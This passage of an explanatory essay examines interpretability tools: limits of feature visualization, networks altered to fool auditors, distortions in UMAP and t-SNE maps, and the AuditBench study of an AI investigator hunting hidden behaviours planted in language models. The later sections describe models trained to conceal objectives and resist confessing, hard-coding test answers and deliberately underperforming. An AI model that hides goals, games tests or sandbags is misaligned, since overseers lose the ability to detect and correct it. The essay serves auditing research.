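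Both methods work only if someone deliberately alters the network. Geirhos and colleagues say this may rarely be plausible, though a company could do it to hide something from an outside auditor. They built these networks mainly to find out what to look for in ordinary ones.

### How an ordinary network processes the pictures

The altered network sends photographs and feature visualizations along different paths. Geirhos and colleagues tested whether an unaltered InceptionV1 does something similar by making a feature visualization for each class and comparing the activations it produced with those from photographs of the class. They scored the similarity so that 1 means the visualization is as similar to the photographs as the photographs are to one another, and 0 means it is only as similar to them as photographs of a different class are.

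The similarity was close to 0 in the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Some difference is natural in the earliest layers, since an optimized picture has unusual colours and textures. But the middle layers detect parts of objects, and a good optimized picture of a cat should activate the same part detectors as a photo of a cat.

This is good evidence against treating such pictures as typical examples of a class. It applies less directly to an activation atlas, because an atlas picture of mixed4c is made to reproduce activations that photographs caused in that layer. The layers before mixed4c could still process the picture quite differently from a photograph.

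### Why the strongest response reveals so little

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a more general limit on feature visualization. At best, it finds the inputs that activate a neuron most and least, but many different neurons can share those same inputs.

Take two neurons that respond to fur and eyes, each measured from 0 to 1:

- The first neuron's activation is 0.9 × fur + 0.1 × eyes.
- The second neuron's activation is 0.1 × fur + 0.9 × eyes.

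Both neurons are most active when fur and eyes are fully present and least active when neither is, so their feature visualizations could be identical. But a photograph with fur and no eyes activates the first neuron at 0.9 and the second at 0.1. Someone who has only the visualizations can't tell whether such a photograph will activate a neuron near the top or the bottom of its range.

Without any pictures, a person who knows the range can always guess the midpoint, and the error will be at most:

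(highest activation − lowest activation) / 2

According to the theorem, no way of reading the two extreme images can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general. The same is true of several much simpler kinds of function, including weighted sums of more than one input, as in the example. Such a guarantee requires strong extra knowledge, such as knowing that the neuron depends linearly on a single input.

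The theorem is about the worst case, and real neurons are often easier to interpret. Participants in the 2020 study could not have reached 82% if the pictures were useless. But the theorem means that the pictures alone are not enough when a wrong reading could have serious consequences, because they don't show whether the neuron is one of the difficult cases.

### Pairing the pictures with photographs

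Defenders of feature visualization can reply that nobody should use it alone. *Feature Visualization* already recommended checking optimized images against real examples, and noted that a dataset contains images that activate a neuron across its full range. In the fur-and-eyes example, a photograph with only fur and one with only eyes would settle the question. Geirhos and colleagues likewise advise combining optimized images with photographs, and using the optimized images to form hypotheses rather than confirm them.

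The 2021 experiment tested a version of this advice. One group of workers saw five photographs and four feature visualizations for each neuron, and did no better than those who saw only one type. But all five photographs were among those that activate the neuron most, so, like the optimized images, they revealed little about what activates it less strongly. Photographs from the middle of the range would add more information. Summit's ten example patches per neuron are also the ones with the highest activations, so a cautious user would need to look at other patches too.

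Even photographs are not completely reliable. Geirhos and colleagues cite later work where researchers manipulated which photographs a neuron appears to prefer.

### How a flat map loses distance and density

A small example with twelve activation vectors shows what can go wrong on a map. To keep the arithmetic simple, each vector is a single number, although one made of 512 numbers would have the same problem:

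| Group | Values | Gap between neighbours | Gap to the nearest other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 97 |
| Feathers | 100, 110, 120, 130 | 10 | 97 |
| Text | 1000, 1001, 1002, 1003 | 1 | 870 |

If UMAP links each vector to its two nearest neighbours, all the links stay inside the groups. Moving the text group from 1000 to 5000 would leave every link unchanged, so the links contain no information about how far away the text group is. The map could show text close to fur, or even between fur and feathers.

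The difference in density also disappears. UMAP scales each distance by how far the point is from its neighbours. A gap of 10 in the feather group therefore counts about as much as a gap of 1 in the fur group, and the two groups take up similar amounts of space on the map.

t-SNE compares all pairs instead of using links, but the similarity between distant points is so close to zero that the result is much the same.

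### Critics and defenders of these maps

A map may also break continuous data into pieces. *EmbedOR* (2025) compared several methods on data from brain cells and measured how much each one stretches the distance between points that are close in the original data. t-SNE stretched these distances very little, while UMAP stretched them significantly more and pulled some clusters apart unnecessarily. In one dataset, t-SNE and especially UMAP broke a continuous path of cell development into fragments.

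*Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (2024) traces severe distortions to points where the maps are discontinuous. Near such a point, two almost identical vectors can end up far apart. A user of an activation atlas might then see two separate regions and infer that the network distinguishes two features, when it has one feature that varies gradually.

Some distortion is unavoidable. In 512 dimensions, 513 points can all be equally far apart, but on a plane only three can. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) cites a proof that any method of drawing data in a fixed number of dimensions misrepresents neighbours for almost all inputs. It also cites experiments by Chari and Pachter, who found high distortion in maps of single-cell data and concluded that t-SNE and UMAP are unreliable for exploring data.

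*Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025) gives the best defence of maps that distort large distances. Methods that try to preserve all distances often produce useless maps, because distances in many dimensions tend to be nearly equal and a plane can't reproduce them. Kendiukhov's features are an example of this problem, since most of them pointed at nearly right angles to one another. A map that gives up on large distances can at least keep many of the neighbours.

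This defence covers only which pictures are next to each other. The paper also notes that UMAP pulls neighbours together more strongly than t-SNE does, so how compact a cluster looks depends partly on the method.

Some newer methods are designed to keep more of the large-scale structure. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025), for example, describes a method designed to balance showing each cluster accurately with preserving the distances between clusters.

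### Checking a map against the original data

A user can test many impressions from a map without drawing a better map. The simplest check is to take a point, list its ten nearest neighbours in the original data and count how many are also among its ten nearest on the map. If only two are, the map isn't reliable around that point. To check whether two neighbouring cells of an atlas are similar, the user can compare the cosine between their average vectors with the cosines for more distant cells.

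*From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning* (2022) treats t-SNE and UMAP as points on a continuous range, and recommends looking at several layouts to avoid reading too much into any one of them. A structure that appears in all of them could still be an error that related methods share, so checking the original data is more reliable.

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) show how to combine these checks. They studied a small language model with 16 attention heads and represented each token, in context, as a vector of 16 numbers describing how the heads affect the prediction of that token. UMAP arranged the tokens in a snake-like shape, with stripes for different kinds of token.

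Wang and colleagues then analysed the 16 numbers directly and found that, at the end of training, a single direction accounted for about 95% of the variation between tokens, so the data really were long and thin. They also averaged the original vectors for each kind of token, which confirmed differences that had appeared in the map. When they trained three more copies of the model from different starting points, the maps of these copies had largely the same arrangement. They limited their claims to large patterns that depend on which points are near each other, since UMAP preserves this nearness best.

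### When users trust a tool too much

Few users will run such checks if the display already looks convincing. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied how data scientists used two other interpretability tools to look for common problems in data and models. One was InterpretML's version of generalized additive models, which predict by adding up a separate curve for each feature. The other was SHAP, which divides a prediction among the input features.

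The researchers first interviewed six people about problems they often encountered, then observed 11 data scientists working with the tools and surveyed 197 more. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, a summary of the study for a university course, Jude (2020) writes that the results indicate that data scientists tend to over-trust these tools.

The What-If Tool's charts can lead users to make the same mistake. A partial dependence plot that omits the dip in the census model looks just as precise as one that shows it. Participants' confident descriptions of DINOv2's features suggest that displays of a network's internals have this problem too.

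The papers that introduced the four tools report no experiment measuring how many more faults people find with a tool than without it. Such an experiment needs a fault the researchers already know about and a group that searches for it without the tool. Observing people at work can reveal over-trust, but it can't measure this difference.

### Searching for planted behaviours in language models

In the largest recent test of this kind, AI agents instead of people investigate language models. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one version subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

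Each behaviour appears in four versions. Two learned it from example conversations and two from documents that describe it. The researchers then used two methods to train the models not to confess. The stronger method explicitly penalizes confessions, so the models trained with it are harder to investigate.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could always chat with the target model, and in most conditions it had one other tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. The experiment ran 896 investigations per tool, 16 on each of the 56 models.

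The black-box tools change how the investigator prompts the target. Prefilling forces the target's reply to begin with chosen words. Text completion removes the chat format and has the target continue raw text. User sampling makes the target write the user's next message instead of its own. In the assisted versions, a second language model writes many varied prompts for the investigator.

The white-box tools read or change activations. Besides sparse autoencoders, they include the logit lens, which converts activations from a middle layer into predicted words, and activation oracles, which are language models that describe activations in plain language. The other two steer the target by adding a vector to its activations. These are some of the overall success rates:

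| Tool added to chat | Uses internals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Text completion, assisted | No | 58.0% |
| User sampling, assisted | No | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, assisted | No | 51.6% |
| The same three, unassisted | No | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

White-box tools helped most with the easiest targets, which had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confessing. For these models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%. The tools made little difference for models that had learned from conversations and received the same weaker training. For models given the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by almost four percentage points on average.

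### Why useful evidence did not always help

Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, but they clearly helped with one model, which was sceptical of AI regulation. With chat alone, the investigator discovered this scepticism in 1 of 16 attempts. With the autoencoder, it succeeded in 8, after features for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. It succeeded in 15 attempts with either assisted prefilling or assisted text completion.

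No white-box tool helped with the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers. Assisted user sampling succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on how the model had learned the behaviour, because the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The three tools that read activations used a fixed set of 50 general prompts. If none of these mentioned Anthropic, the relevant features may never have become active. An activation atlas can likewise miss features that its sample inputs don't activate.

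In other cases a tool displayed useful evidence but the investigator failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that just returned the expected test answers. The autoencoder displayed features for programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Steering models towards honesty was worse than using no tool because it often made them admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator pursued these false leads.

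The comparison between black-box and white-box tools is not entirely even, because the best black-box tools used a second model to write varied prompts and were no better than chat without it. Sheshadri and colleagues filtered the output of several white-box tools, but they think better support could improve these tools' results further. A stronger investigator might also make better use of the same evidence. Training a model narrowly to have one behaviour may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops by itself, so these tests could be easier than real investigations.

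Sheshadri and colleagues also describe two earlier contests in which human teams looked for behaviours planted in models. In one, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective. In the other, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. An outside investigator can observe little when a model hides an ability, so access to the model's internals may matter more for this fault than for the behaviours in AuditBench.
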